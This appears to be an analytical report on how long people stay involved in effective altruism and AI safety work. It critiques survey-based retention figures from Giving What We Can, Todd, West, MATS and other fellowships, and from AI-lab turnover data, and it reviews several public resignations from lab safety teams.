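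The one-year result shows that most of these losses were not departures. Only 27% of those who gave an address in 2017 turned up again in 2018. It is very unlikely that three quarters of the community left in twelve months, and the 2015 group barely shrank between its second and third years. If 90% of the 2017 respondents were still involved a year later, the method found only three in ten of the people who stayed. At that rate, the 15% for the 2015 group would correspond to real retention of about half after three years.

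Wildeford's second method compared totals instead of tracking individuals. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, so at least that many were involved by then. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. Dividing 885 by 1,500 gives 59%, and Wildeford reported retention of roughly 60% after four to five years.

This avoids the trouble with email addresses, but the 885 need not be the same people as the 1,500. Some who had joined by 2014 but missed that year's survey make up for others who left. The result also depends on how well each survey reached the community. Suppose 3,000 people were involved in 2014, so that half of them answered. If only 1,200 of them remained by 2018 and three quarters answered, there would be about 900 responses. There would be about as many if 2,400 remained and 37% answered. True retention could therefore be 40% or 80%, depending on a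 response rate that nobody knows. Wildeford sensibly preferred the 60% figure to the 16%, but the 60% describes everyone who fills in a survey, including people with only a slight connection to the movement.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and supports local groups. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021) reports that 50–70% of the people who took part in CEA's projects in 2020 did so again in 2021, based mostly on matching email addresses. A manual check of conference attendees who worked for effective altruist organisations found 95.3% still involved by at least one measure. The second group was more committed to begin with, so the method doesn't account for the whole difference. But a few minutes spent looking up each person will find many whom email matching misses.

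### The people Todd could trace

Todd's review gives most weight to small groups whose members somebody could check by name.

| Group | People | Years followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances giving about 50% of income, or the equivalent | 16 | 5 | 44% fell below that level |
| Acquaintances giving about 10% | 22 | 5 | 64% fell below that level |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011 | 17 | 9 | 18% dropped out |
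| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | 14% dropped out |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% dropped out |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 | None dropped out |
| People with the largest career changes recorded by 80,000 Hours | about 27 | about 2 | None dropped out |

The retreat is the most useful of these because its attendance list dates from 2014, so nobody could have chosen the names based on who later stayed. In 2020, Todd and his colleagues went through the list and counted people as still involved if they were doing something at least as demanding as keeping the Giving What We Can pledge. About ten of the 69 attendees did not meet that standard. All but one of the ten were non-speakers, and the dropout rate among non-speakers was 20%. Todd noticed that the losses were concentrated among newcomers.

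Dropout looks much worse in the two donor groups because it was measured by a stricter test. One member of the community sorted his acquaintances by how much they gave and recorded who was still at the same level five years later. Seven of the 16 people in the 50% group were not, but about five of those seven had only moved down to giving 10%. By the test that Todd applied to the retreat, about two of the 16 dropped out, or 12.5%.

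Small samples make these dropout rates uncertain. One dropout among 24 speakers is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. No dropouts among 27 career changers over two years is compatible with a true rate of about 5% a year. People also seldom leave a path so soon after choosing it.

Todd used all this to make five-year estimates for four levels of involvement, though he described the estimates as not especially robust. The last two columns show the equivalent constant yearly rate and the average stay it implies.

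| Level of involvement | Dropout over 5 years | Yearly rate | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and with close social ties to the community | 10% | 2.1% | 47 years |
| The 2,000 most engaged people | 20% | 4.5% | 22 years |
| Engaged by their own account, without close social ties | 30% | 7.1% | 14 years |
| Pledge members not otherwise involved | 40% | 10.2% | 10 years |

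People usually quote these figures as dropout rates, but Todd wrote that he was focusing on decreasing involvement, which includes people who cut back without leaving, so the rates for leaving altogether should be lower. For the last group, though, the newer pledge records suggest that 40% was too low, since about 70% of all members no longer record donations after five years.

The boundary between the groups is also vague. In *Retention in EA*, West (2021) matched the 20% group to the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of an engaged member, which the centre thought 1,500 to 2,500 people met. A commenter on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention* pointed out that more than half of EA Survey respondents meet that definition. Many of them would belong in Todd's 30% group.

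### From five years to a whole career

The conversion in the table assumes that people are equally likely to leave in any year. If 80% remain after five years, then e^(−5δ) = 0.8, which gives δ = −ln(0.8)/5, or about 4.5% a year. The average stay is 1/δ, or about 22 years. West made the same calculation with slightly different rounding and got 45, 22, 14 and 9 years for the four groups.

The 22-year figure extrapolates from five or six years of observation to the length of a career. Over that long a period, the mix of people likely to leave and people likely to stay causes a much larger error than it did in the earlier ten-year example.

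Suppose half a group leaves at 30% a year and the other half at 2%. After five years, 22% of the first half and 90% of the second remain, so retention for the whole group is 56%. Fitting a single departure rate to that 56% gives 11.5% a year and an average stay of about nine years. But the first half stays for 3.3 years on average and the second for 50, so the true average is about 27 years, three times that estimate.

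Giving What We Can's records allow a direct test of whether the rate of loss stays constant. In the 2014 intake, the number recording donations fell from 224 in the first year to 117 five years later, a rate of about 13% a year. At that rate, about 70 would still have been recording donations nine years after pledging, but 104 were. A constant rate fitted to the early years therefore overstated the later losses, as expected from the example.

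Todd expected dropout to slow in the same way. He guessed that the rate in years five to ten would be 50–75% of the rate in the first five, and lower still after that. For the most engaged core, he assumed that 10% would drop out in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty. About 70% would then stay for their whole careers, and the average member of the core would stay for roughly 30 years out of a possible 40.

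Careers end, so the 2% half of the example cannot stay for an average of 50 years. If everyone stops after 40 years at most, the average stay falls from 27 years to 15 for the mixed group and from 22 years to about 19 for Todd's 20% group. The 47-year average for Todd's top group is also longer than most working lives.

Dropout may also rise again in middle age. Most members were under 35 when Todd wrote, so few had reached the age when people commonly have children and buy houses. He had not seen many of the parents he knew leave, but thought evidence from other kinds of activism suggested that involvement declines with age.

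His estimates also assume that the movement continues in roughly its current form. He preferred to estimate the chance of collapse separately and let readers add it. A 2% yearly chance of a collapse that ended everyone's involvement would raise the 4.5% rate to 6.5% and cut the average stay from 22 years to about 15.

The extrapolation matters more over longer horizons. In the mixed group, the expected-service formula with the fitted single rate gives 6.0 years of work over the next ten, compared with a true figure of 6.1. Over 24 years, it gives 8.2, compared with a true figure of 11.2. Someone who expects the outcome of AI development to be settled within a decade can use a five-year dropout figure with little error, as long as that figure is right.

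### Religious youth groups, vegetarians and civil rights volunteers

West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, spent a day in early 2021 looking for figures from other movements to compare with Todd's 20%. He concluded that effective altruism was probably slightly better than average at keeping highly engaged members, and unlikely to be much worse.

West's first comparison was with young people who had belonged to youth ministries at Southern Baptist megachurches in the United States. Among those in the most committed category, 42% no longer described themselves as highly involved in church. The respondents had left the youth groups between zero and nine years earlier, and West calculated that a constant dropout rate of 14.5% a year, or 54% over five years, would produce this result.

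The commenter AGB objected that the comparison used two different definitions of leaving. Todd had counted retreat attendees as retained if they still did at least the equivalent of keeping a pledge, so a committed person could cut back a lot and still count. West had counted former youth group members as lost if they fell from the highest level of involvement to the next one down. Only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement, which is about 10% over five years by West's own method. With that definition, the churches' losses are lower than Todd's 20% instead of much higher.

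West replied that the 8% was hard to interpret because the researcher had found participants through church mailing lists and Facebook groups. People who answer a survey from their church probably still attend it. The criticism is fair, but the same recruitment method must also have made the 42% too low. Neither church figure is exactly comparable to Todd's final estimates, because those include some reduced involvement.

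For vegetarians, West used an estimate from Animal Charity Evaluators that people stay vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years on average, which implies that 53–77% give up within five years. His summary table instead gives the yearly rates, 14–26%, a mistake he acknowledged. His opening statement that vegetarians do as well as or slightly better than effective altruists appears to rest on that mistake. Another commenter noted that the average combines people who soon give up with current vegetarians, whose expected stay is 32 to 49 years. This is another mixed group that a constant rate describes poorly.

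The civil rights comparison has the longest follow-up. Freedom Summer was a 1964 campaign in which volunteers, mostly students, worked despite severe violence. About 20 years later, researchers traced the volunteers and people who had signed up but then withdrawn. They found that 48% of the volunteers were still active in some social movement, compared with 33% of those who withdrew. West estimated the equivalent five-year dropout rates at 15% and 24%, respectively. Todd's 20% falls between them.

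The dropout rate again depends on the measure. Only 11% of the volunteers were very involved in the antinuclear movement after 20 years, which West converted to a five-year dropout rate of 42%. But they had volunteered for civil rights, and many may have felt that their work was largely done after the Civil Rights Act of 1968. Comparing the volunteers with those who withdrew before the summer is more informative than any of the rates. People who had done more at the start were more likely to be active two decades later, although people who go through with such a summer may be more persistent anyway.

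### Reasons people gave for leaving

For the first part of *Retention in EA*, West spoke to about 20 people and asked why engaged members leave. Eleven mentioned, without prompting, that people can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement about causes or conflict with other members. Seven described people who stepped back temporarily after a major life event and never returned, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Several added that members rarely leave for a single reason.

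West's colleagues had recommended most of these people for their knowledge of retention. They were reporting why others had left, and may have noticed public quarrels more readily than private illnesses. David Moss, who worked on the EA Survey, pointed out that the 2019 survey had asked a larger and probably more representative sample about engaged people they knew who had left, and received 178 responses. But respondents chose from a fixed list of reasons that left out personal problems and being too busy, which many people wrote in under related questions.

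The most common answer, that people couldn't find a way to contribute, is also the hardest to interpret. One reader wondered whether some of them had failed to get jobs at effective altruist organisations and gone on to do useful work elsewhere. West would not have counted anyone who did so as a leaver. But he thought some people had read a short list of recommended careers, found that none suited them and wrongly concluded that the movement had no place for them.

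When West asked what keeps people involved, 12 people mentioned friends and community, twice as many as mentioned moral motivation. This fits Todd's view that social ties predict retention better than anything else. It also means losses can spread, because people have less reason to stay when their friends leave.

### How old the figures are, and what they mean for AI safety staff

Most of this evidence predates the collapse of FTX in November 2022, after which members' satisfaction with the community fell. The EA Survey analysis ends in 2018, Todd's review in 2020 and West's comparisons in early 2021. Giving What We Can's records are the main exception, because they follow each intake through the membership year that began in 2023.

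The membership records show no wave of departures among established donors. Of the people who joined from 2013 to 2016, 684 recorded a donation in the membership year that began in 2019, and 573 did in the one that began in 2023. The yearly losses were 5.0%, 2.5%, 5.2% and 4.7%. The last two, which cover the period around and after the collapse, are close to the first. The average, 4.4%, happens to be almost the same as the rate for Todd's 20% group.

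Recruitment changed far more. The number of new 10% pledges fell from 1,520 in the 2022 intake to 584 in 2023, then rose to 790 in 2024. The records may not yet show some departures. When they were compiled, members could report a regular donation once and have it logged automatically until they cancelled it, so someone who stopped giving without saying so could still appear as a donor. Giving What We Can has since started requiring members to confirm these donations every 12 months, but it did not apply the change to the older data. Such unverified entries made up about a fifth of recorded pledge donations in 2023 and 2024.

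Donor retention is an imperfect guide to researcher retention. AI safety researchers should stay longer than pledge members because they are paid for their involvement and have to find another job to leave, whereas pledge members give up a tenth of their income. But a donor can keep giving through a funding cut that would end a researcher's job. The closest match to AI safety researchers is conference attendees who worked for effective altruist organisations. Of these, 95.3% were still involved a year later, but they worked on many causes and the figure covers only one year.

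Effective altruists who leave AI safety for another cause don't count as dropouts from the movement. Neither do those who join an AI company's capabilities team, if other members regard the job as a way of doing good. Among effective altruists who are safety researchers, attrition from AI safety is therefore likely to be higher than dropout from the movement. None of these datasets covers the many people in the field who have never belonged to the movement.

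For someone who has worked in AI safety for several years, 4.5% a year is a reasonable first guess at the attrition rate, and more likely too low than too high. It is a poor guess for someone who has just finished a training programme, because newcomers made up most of the losses at the 2014 retreat, and among people who pledged that year, the number recording donations fell by more than a quarter between the first year and the second.

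## Follow-up of people trained for AI safety

Effective altruism loses people fastest in their first years. If AI safety does too, the attrition that matters most when deciding whether to train more people happens soon after training. Several training programmes have checked what their former participants are doing, but they usually publish one percentage for all graduates. Because the field is so young, few of them graduated more than three or four years ago.

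### Research fellowships and MATS

A research fellowship is a paid, temporary post, usually lasting about three months, in which someone works on a project under an experienced mentor. Most fellows hope to move into the field permanently. The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit that pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, research charities and government institutes.

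For winter 2027, MATS is offering 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can then apply for a 6- to 12-month extension at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. A fellow who takes the full 12-month extension receives about $110,000 in stipends over roughly 15 months.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme and about 120 received offers, so MATS alumni are an unusually strong and determined group. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time "with a high drop-out rate". Much of that dropping out probably happens before people reach MATS, so it doesn't appear in alumni surveys.

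### The 2024 survey and the people who didn't answer

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or control (limiting the harm a system could do even if its goals are wrong). Some 49% of respondents did this work in a job, and 29% did it as independent research.

Seventy-two MATS alumni replied, a response rate of 46%, so there were about 157 alumni in total. About 56 of the respondents were doing alignment or control work. The share for all alumni was therefore between 36% and 90%, depending on how many of the 85 who did not reply were also doing this work.

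Neither extreme is likely, but the estimates between them also vary widely. If people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to be doing this work, the overall share was 57%. Giving What We Can found that members who ignored its first survey were much less likely to have donated than those who answered. Former fellows who have left the field may be less inclined to reply for a similar reason, although researchers with demanding jobs at AI companies might also ignore the email. Counting only people with jobs, the range is 22% to 76%.

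The survey measured what alumni were doing in 2024, whether they had graduated six months or two years earlier. MATS began around 2022, so no respondent could have finished the programme more than about three years before. A high figure could therefore be evidence that most people find a place in the field after training, but it would be very weak evidence of how long they stay.

Retention also doesn't show how much the training contributed. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have entered AI safety anyway and stayed just as long, in which case their retention reflects whom MATS selected.

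### Where the 80% figure comes from

The most quoted retention figure for AI safety, that 80% of MATS alumni remain in the field, comes from MATS's own publicity. In the call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Kidd repeated the figure while raising money for the 2026 programmes. In its call for summer 2026, MATS made the broader claim that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security.

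This figure is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey unless non-respondents were at least as likely as respondents to be in the field. If 80% of the 157 alumni were in the field, then 82% of non-respondents must have been, compared with 78% of respondents. But the later figure also covers people who graduated in 2024, and its "AI safety or security" category may include work that the survey's alignment and control categories left out. Some alumni who were looking for work in 2024 may also have found it by 2025.

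In the winter 2027 notice, the figure is 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026. MATS gives no method for it, and the drop from 80% has at least two possible explanations. Suppose 2025 graduates made up a third of the new total. If earlier alumni were still at 80%, only 65% of the 2025 graduates were in the field, which would suggest that newcomers were finding it harder to get jobs. If the 2025 graduates were at 80%, the share among earlier alumni had fallen to 72.5%. That would mean a net loss of about 9% of them in roughly a year, twice Todd's 4.5% for the core of effective altruism. MATS could settle this by publishing the share for each year's graduates and updating it for the same people.

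Christopher Clay's data on nine fellowships also suggested a figure of about 80%, but he produced it quickly and asked readers to treat it as directional. He used AI tools to extract information from alumni profiles, then used his own judgement rather than a formal definition to decide whether each person worked in AI safety. Some of the people were still on their fellowships, and current fellows are bound to count as working in the field.

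Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed both figures and thought the true share for all fellowships was unlikely to be much above 80%. She thought it might be lower because MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows more easily than other programmes do. Short or remote fellowships may also have weaker results, as may those that admit people who care less about the mission. Żurek added that programmes admitting such people have more opportunity to change what someone does, so lower retention wouldn't necessarily make them less useful.

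Other programmes publish figures that are even harder to compare. Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them and found that LASR Labs claimed 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, Talos claimed 70% (58 of 83), and BlueDot Impact claimed that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot did not define the term. "Gone on to work" can include someone who worked in the field for three months and left. Only two of the 17 programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none published a comparison with rejected applicants.

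### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS (2026) used them in an analysis of its selection process, prepared to help choose fellows for that autumn. The part about careers contains errors that make its retention figures unusable.

MATS sorted 106 of the respondents by their most recent cohort. In its table, the share at an AI safety organisation ranges from 83% to 100% by cohort, and the overall total is about 101 of the 106 people. MATS gives the share as "50–80%+" in the text below the table. The table also shows about 81% of respondents at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. In the latest cohort, all 18 people are at a frontier lab and 17 are at an AI safety organisation. These columns can't both describe people's main jobs unless nearly every frontier lab also counts as a safety organisation,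 so the replies may be in the wrong categories.

The text and table are also inconsistent about the programme's benefits. According to the text, alumni mentioned skills less often than professional connections or a stronger CV, but the table lists 32 mentions of skills, 30 of CVs and 24 of connections.

Even with the table corrected, the survey covers only alumni who chose to answer. MATS warns that the replies come heavily from engaged and successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. MATS had trained 446 people by about the end of 2025. If it sent the survey to all of them, about 28% replied, a much lower rate than in 2024.

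In addition, 33 of the 106 people in the table belonged to the summer 2025 programme or its extension, so they were fellows during or shortly before the survey. Some may have named MATS itself as their AI safety organisation. Their answers help establish whether fellows enjoyed the programme or published their research, but contain almost no information about attrition.

### Five months after an extension

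A smaller study of one MATS cohort is more informative. MATS ran its fifth programme in winter 2023–24, with 63 scholars. Fifty of them applied for an extension and 36 got one, which ran from April to July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, Henning Bartsch and his colleagues at MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36.

Eleven of the 18 people (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid work. The largest groups were independent researchers (six) and PhD students (four). The summary gives the share working at technical safety organisations as 6%, while a later passage gives about 17% at "established orgs", a difference of only two people.

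Because 18 people didn't take part, the share of the whole extension group working full-time on safety could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%. Even if the 18 who did take part were typical, finding three unemployed people among them is compatible with an underlying unemployment rate of about 4% to 41%.

The study is still valuable because it describes what people had wanted to do. Near the end of the extension, 16 scholars answered a survey about their plans, and almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Bartsch and his colleagues found one clear case of a scholar doing so as planned. They found no clear case of a scholar joining a frontier lab as planned, though one took a technical job outside safety at such a company. Two had entered or continued a PhD as planned, and one had co-founded a safety organisation.

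Everyone had worked on the extension full-time and nobody had left early, so most of these scholars were still motivated when the programme ended. But there were fewer jobs than people who wanted them. MATS also blamed a lack of backup plans, gaps in technical experience and the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme into an ordinary research job. It called the unemployment a partial failure of its own preparations for people leaving the programme, and proposed regular career coaching and earlier help for fellows at risk, such as those with visa problems.

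Whether the three unemployed scholars count as attrition depends on what they did next. The field lost a few months of their work if they found safety jobs in January 2025, but the rest of their careers if they gave up and became software engineers.

### Moving from one temporary post to another

A fellow can remain in AI safety for several years without holding a permanent job. She might spend three months at one fellowship and a year on its extension, then live on a grant until another fellowship accepts her. Each survey would correctly count her as retained, but she has to keep finding new posts and may be much more likely to leave than a colleague with a permanent contract. High retention among recent graduates could partly reflect people moving between temporary posts in this way.

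If one in ten people on six-month posts failed to find another each time and left the field, about 19% would leave in a year, more than four times the 4.5% estimated for established members of effective altruism. A survey halfway through a post would show all of them still working.

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. Those two groups add up to 152, which is 13 more than 139, so 13 people had done other fellowships both before and after.

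| Fellowship | People | Did another before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and was surprised that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. This seemed to him not very efficient. A reader replied that a fellowship pays for a career change and provides a mentor, and that doing two could be normal because some people need three months to make the change and others need six.

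The table partly supports the reply. People were about twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, while the reverse was true for MATS. Clay also found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme that takes many beginners, and 13 between GovAI and ERA. Another reader, who had applied to several fellowships, thought MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. If so, many of these moves are steps towards more senior work, since aimless circulation would produce a more even pattern.

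Repeat fellowships also can't explain most of the reported retention. If 80% of Clay's group were in AI safety, that would be about 518 people. Even if all 72 people who did a later fellowship were among them and still on one, removing them would leave 446, or 69% of the group. Many of the 72 had presumably moved on to other work, so the true reduction would be smaller.

But fellowships are only one kind of temporary post. Clay doesn't count an extension as a later fellowship, although the current MATS extension can last four times as long as the original programme. In the summer 2026 call, MATS expected about 75% of fellows to continue into an extension, so someone who finished the main programme a year ago may still be at MATS. Independent researchers are another large group, making up 29% of respondents in 2024 and a third of those in the extension study. Many depend on short grants. The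 jobs Clay counted could also include fixed-term contracts.

The number of people now finishing fellowships makes circulation more likely. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. Kidd has estimated that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. If 80% of the 2026 graduates stayed, the field would need room for at least 1,600 more people. If it had 4,000 staff and grew at the 21% rate estimated for technical safety organisations, it would add about 840 posts in a year. Departures would open more posts, but some would go to experienced candidates who had never done a fellowship.

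Part of the gap comes from double-counting people who complete two fellowships in a year, and some graduates return to universities where they can continue safety research. Even so, these figures suggest that retention will fall, hiring will speed up considerably, or more people will wait in temporary posts. Żurek also reports that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise new ones, so they struggle to hire juniors even when they have the money.

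A second fellowship should therefore count as retention, since the person is still doing safety research, but not as evidence of a settled career. Checking again on two-time fellows a year or two later would be a useful test. If most had permanent posts, the reply to Clay would be right, but if most had left or were on a third fellowship, his worry about inefficiency would look better founded.

### How long scientists stay

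Academic science has the same shortage of permanent posts and much longer records. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) covers half a century of publications in astronomy, ecology and robotics. It groups researchers by when they first published and measures how long it took for half of each group to stop publishing. That time fell from 35 years for those who started in the 1960s to five years for those who started in the 2010s.

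If people leave at a constant rate, these half-lives correspond to losses of 2% and 13% a year. Losing 13% a year would leave about 76% of a group after two years, close to what MATS reports for alumni who had mostly graduated within the previous few years. The 75–80% figures are therefore compatible with careers as short as those of recent scientists, or with much longer ones.

The comparison is limited because Milojević and her colleagues measured publishing careers. An astronomer who moves into teaching, or a roboticist who joins a company and stops writing papers, counts as having left even if she still uses the same skills. Much AI safety work, including policy advice and security, produces few academic papers, so the same method would exaggerate attrition from the field. The scientists also entered the data with their first paper, and many were probably students who never intended to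 stay, whereas MATS fellows have passed a demanding selection process and said they want a career in AI safety.

The share of scientists who spent their whole careers as supporting authors, never leading a paper, also rose from 25% to 60% over the period. Milojević and her colleagues describe this as the growth of a temporary scientific workforce. A large field can last for decades with many people passing through it, but it has to keep paying to train their replacements.

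They also found that early productivity was somewhat associated with staying longer, but that neither early productivity nor early citations reliably predicted who would stay. Training programmes often report their fellows' papers and citations. If AI safety resembles these sciences, a good publication record in the first year is weak evidence that someone will still be in the field ten years later.

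### Why short follow-up cannot show career length

An alumni survey groups together fellows who never find a place in the field after training and those who find one and later leave. Over a couple of years, these two kinds of loss can produce the same retention figure, though they imply very different careers.

Suppose 80% of a group is working in AI safety two years after graduating. It may be that everyone found work in the field and about 11% then left each year, or that one in eight never found a post and the rest left at 4.5% a year. The table shows what would happen if these rates continued.

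| What happened after training | Still in the field after 2 years | After 10 years | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone found work, then 11% left each year | 80% | 33% | 7% |
| One in eight never found work, then 4.5% of the others left each year | 80% | 56% | 30% |

In the first case, the field should improve existing jobs or find out why people leave them. In the second, it should create more junior posts or train fewer people.

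Thomas-Walters has suggested using the scores programmes already give applicants to compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Researchers could use LinkedIn and conference proceedings to find out who in each group was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. This would avoid relying on alumni to answer surveys, and would give an estimate of what the training added for applicants near the cutoff. Most cohorts are too small for this on their own, so several programmes would probably have to combine their data.

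Kidd replied that MATS was preparing a new impact analysis, but he objected to a reader's suggestion of choosing fellows at random. He wrote that mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections apply less to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses past decisions and wouldn't change who gets a place. Another reader, who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, argued that the best three participants in a group of 15 may matter more than all the others, and that comparing people near the cutoff would reveal little about those three.

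Even this design would have to continue well beyond 18 months to measure career length. Of 100 alumni working in the field a year after graduating, about 84 would remain four years later if 4.5% left each year, and about 64 if 11% did. The margin of error would be at most about nine or ten percentage points, so looking up 100 people by name would probably be enough to tell the two rates apart. The roughly 157 alumni MATS contacted in 2024 would be a large enough group to start with.

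## Departures from laboratories and moves into capabilities work

Many people trained in AI safety hope to work at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Analysts can track these companies' staff through public career profiles instead of surveys. These datasets are much larger than any alumni survey, but they measure how long people stay with one employer, which may be far shorter than their time in the field.

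### How long staff stay

The best-known comparison comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn. Among people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, it calculated the share who were still there after two years. The last column of the table converts this share into a yearly rate, assuming people leave at a constant pace.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly rate of leaving |
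|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 20% |
| Meta | 64% | 22% |

Press reports described the measure differently. Fortune (2025) gave 80% as Anthropic's retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had started a month earlier and had hardly had time to leave. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, wrote that the employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's own description.

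The figures cover all staff, including recruiters, lawyers and salespeople. SignalFire (2026) found that human resources, finance and legal staff alone made up about a sixth of the workforce at six leading AI laboratories. A company-wide figure is therefore weak evidence of retention on a small safety team. If safety researchers were 5% of Anthropic's recruits and only half of them stayed, the company could still retain 80% overall by keeping 82% of everyone else.

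The comparison with Meta is especially weak. LinkedIn has no separate company profile for Meta's AI division, so SignalFire used the whole company, which cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023. Profiles can also be out of date, which makes retention look better than it is. Jackson names two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their public profiles.

Anthropic's 80% matches the 80% that MATS reported for its alumni only by coincidence, because MATS counted people working in AI safety for any employer.

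SignalFire's 2026 report has no newer retention figures for the laboratories, but it gives yearly attrition of about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies, compared with about 13% for sales and design staff. These rates include long-serving employees, who tend to leave less often than recent recruits, so Anthropic's 11% may not indicate worse retention than the engineers' 9%.

More recent data cover only technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

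These ratios depend on hiring as much as on departures. A company of constant size hires one person for each one who leaves, whether it loses 2% of its staff a year or 40%. But if a company's headcount grows by a proportion g each year and it hires k people per departure, its yearly rate of leaving is

δ = ln(1 + g) / (k − 1)

Zeki estimates that technical headcount grew by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Combining these figures with the 2025 hiring ratios gives departure rates of about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI. Both departure rates are rough, because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022. They are lower than the rates from SignalFire's data, perhaps because technical staff stay longer, or because employees had more reason to hold on to their shares as the companies became more valuable.

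Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people listed as authors on DeepMind's paper about AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structure, have left the company. The paper came out in 2021, so this is a loss of about 12% a year, the same rate that SignalFire's figure implies for DeepMind's recruits. But competitors had unusually strong reasons to approach the AlphaFold team, and few safety researchers are as famous.

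Estimating attrition from AI safety using any of these rates requires knowing what leavers did next. If safety staff leave a company at Anthropic's overall rate of 20% in two years, and half of those who leave take safety jobs elsewhere, the field loses about 5% a year, close to Todd's estimate for the core of effective altruism. If only a quarter do, it loses about 8% a year.

Staff often move between the large laboratories. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. According to Zeki, 60% of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A safety researcher who moves may continue the same research or take a better-paid job making models more powerful, and neither dataset shows which.

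### Closed teams and public resignations

Individual cases show where people went, and often why. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups.

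Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and he thought new products had taken precedence over safety. He stayed in AI safety, joining Anthropic the same month. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd describes him as co-leading alignment science there.

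Sutskever made no such complaint in public. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and a month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only aim is to build a safe superintelligence. Its purpose is safety, but its work requires building an extremely powerful AI system, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether he left AI safety.

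John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment work after Leike resigned, then moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research, and he said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment work. Six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company with a broader purpose. Someone tracking his career would have counted him as still in the field in late 2024 but might have counted him as having left it in 2025.

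Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time AGI arrived. He stayed in the field and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The company described the change as routine reorganisation. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the half-dozen or so other members moved to other jobs at the company. Despite its name, the team worked mostly on communication, so the field probably lost little technical research when it closed.

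Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against the misuse of AI, was one of two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week. He wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises, and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to return to Britain, stay out of public view for a while and perhaps study poetry. Unless he returns to safety research, his departure is the clearest loss to the field among these cases.

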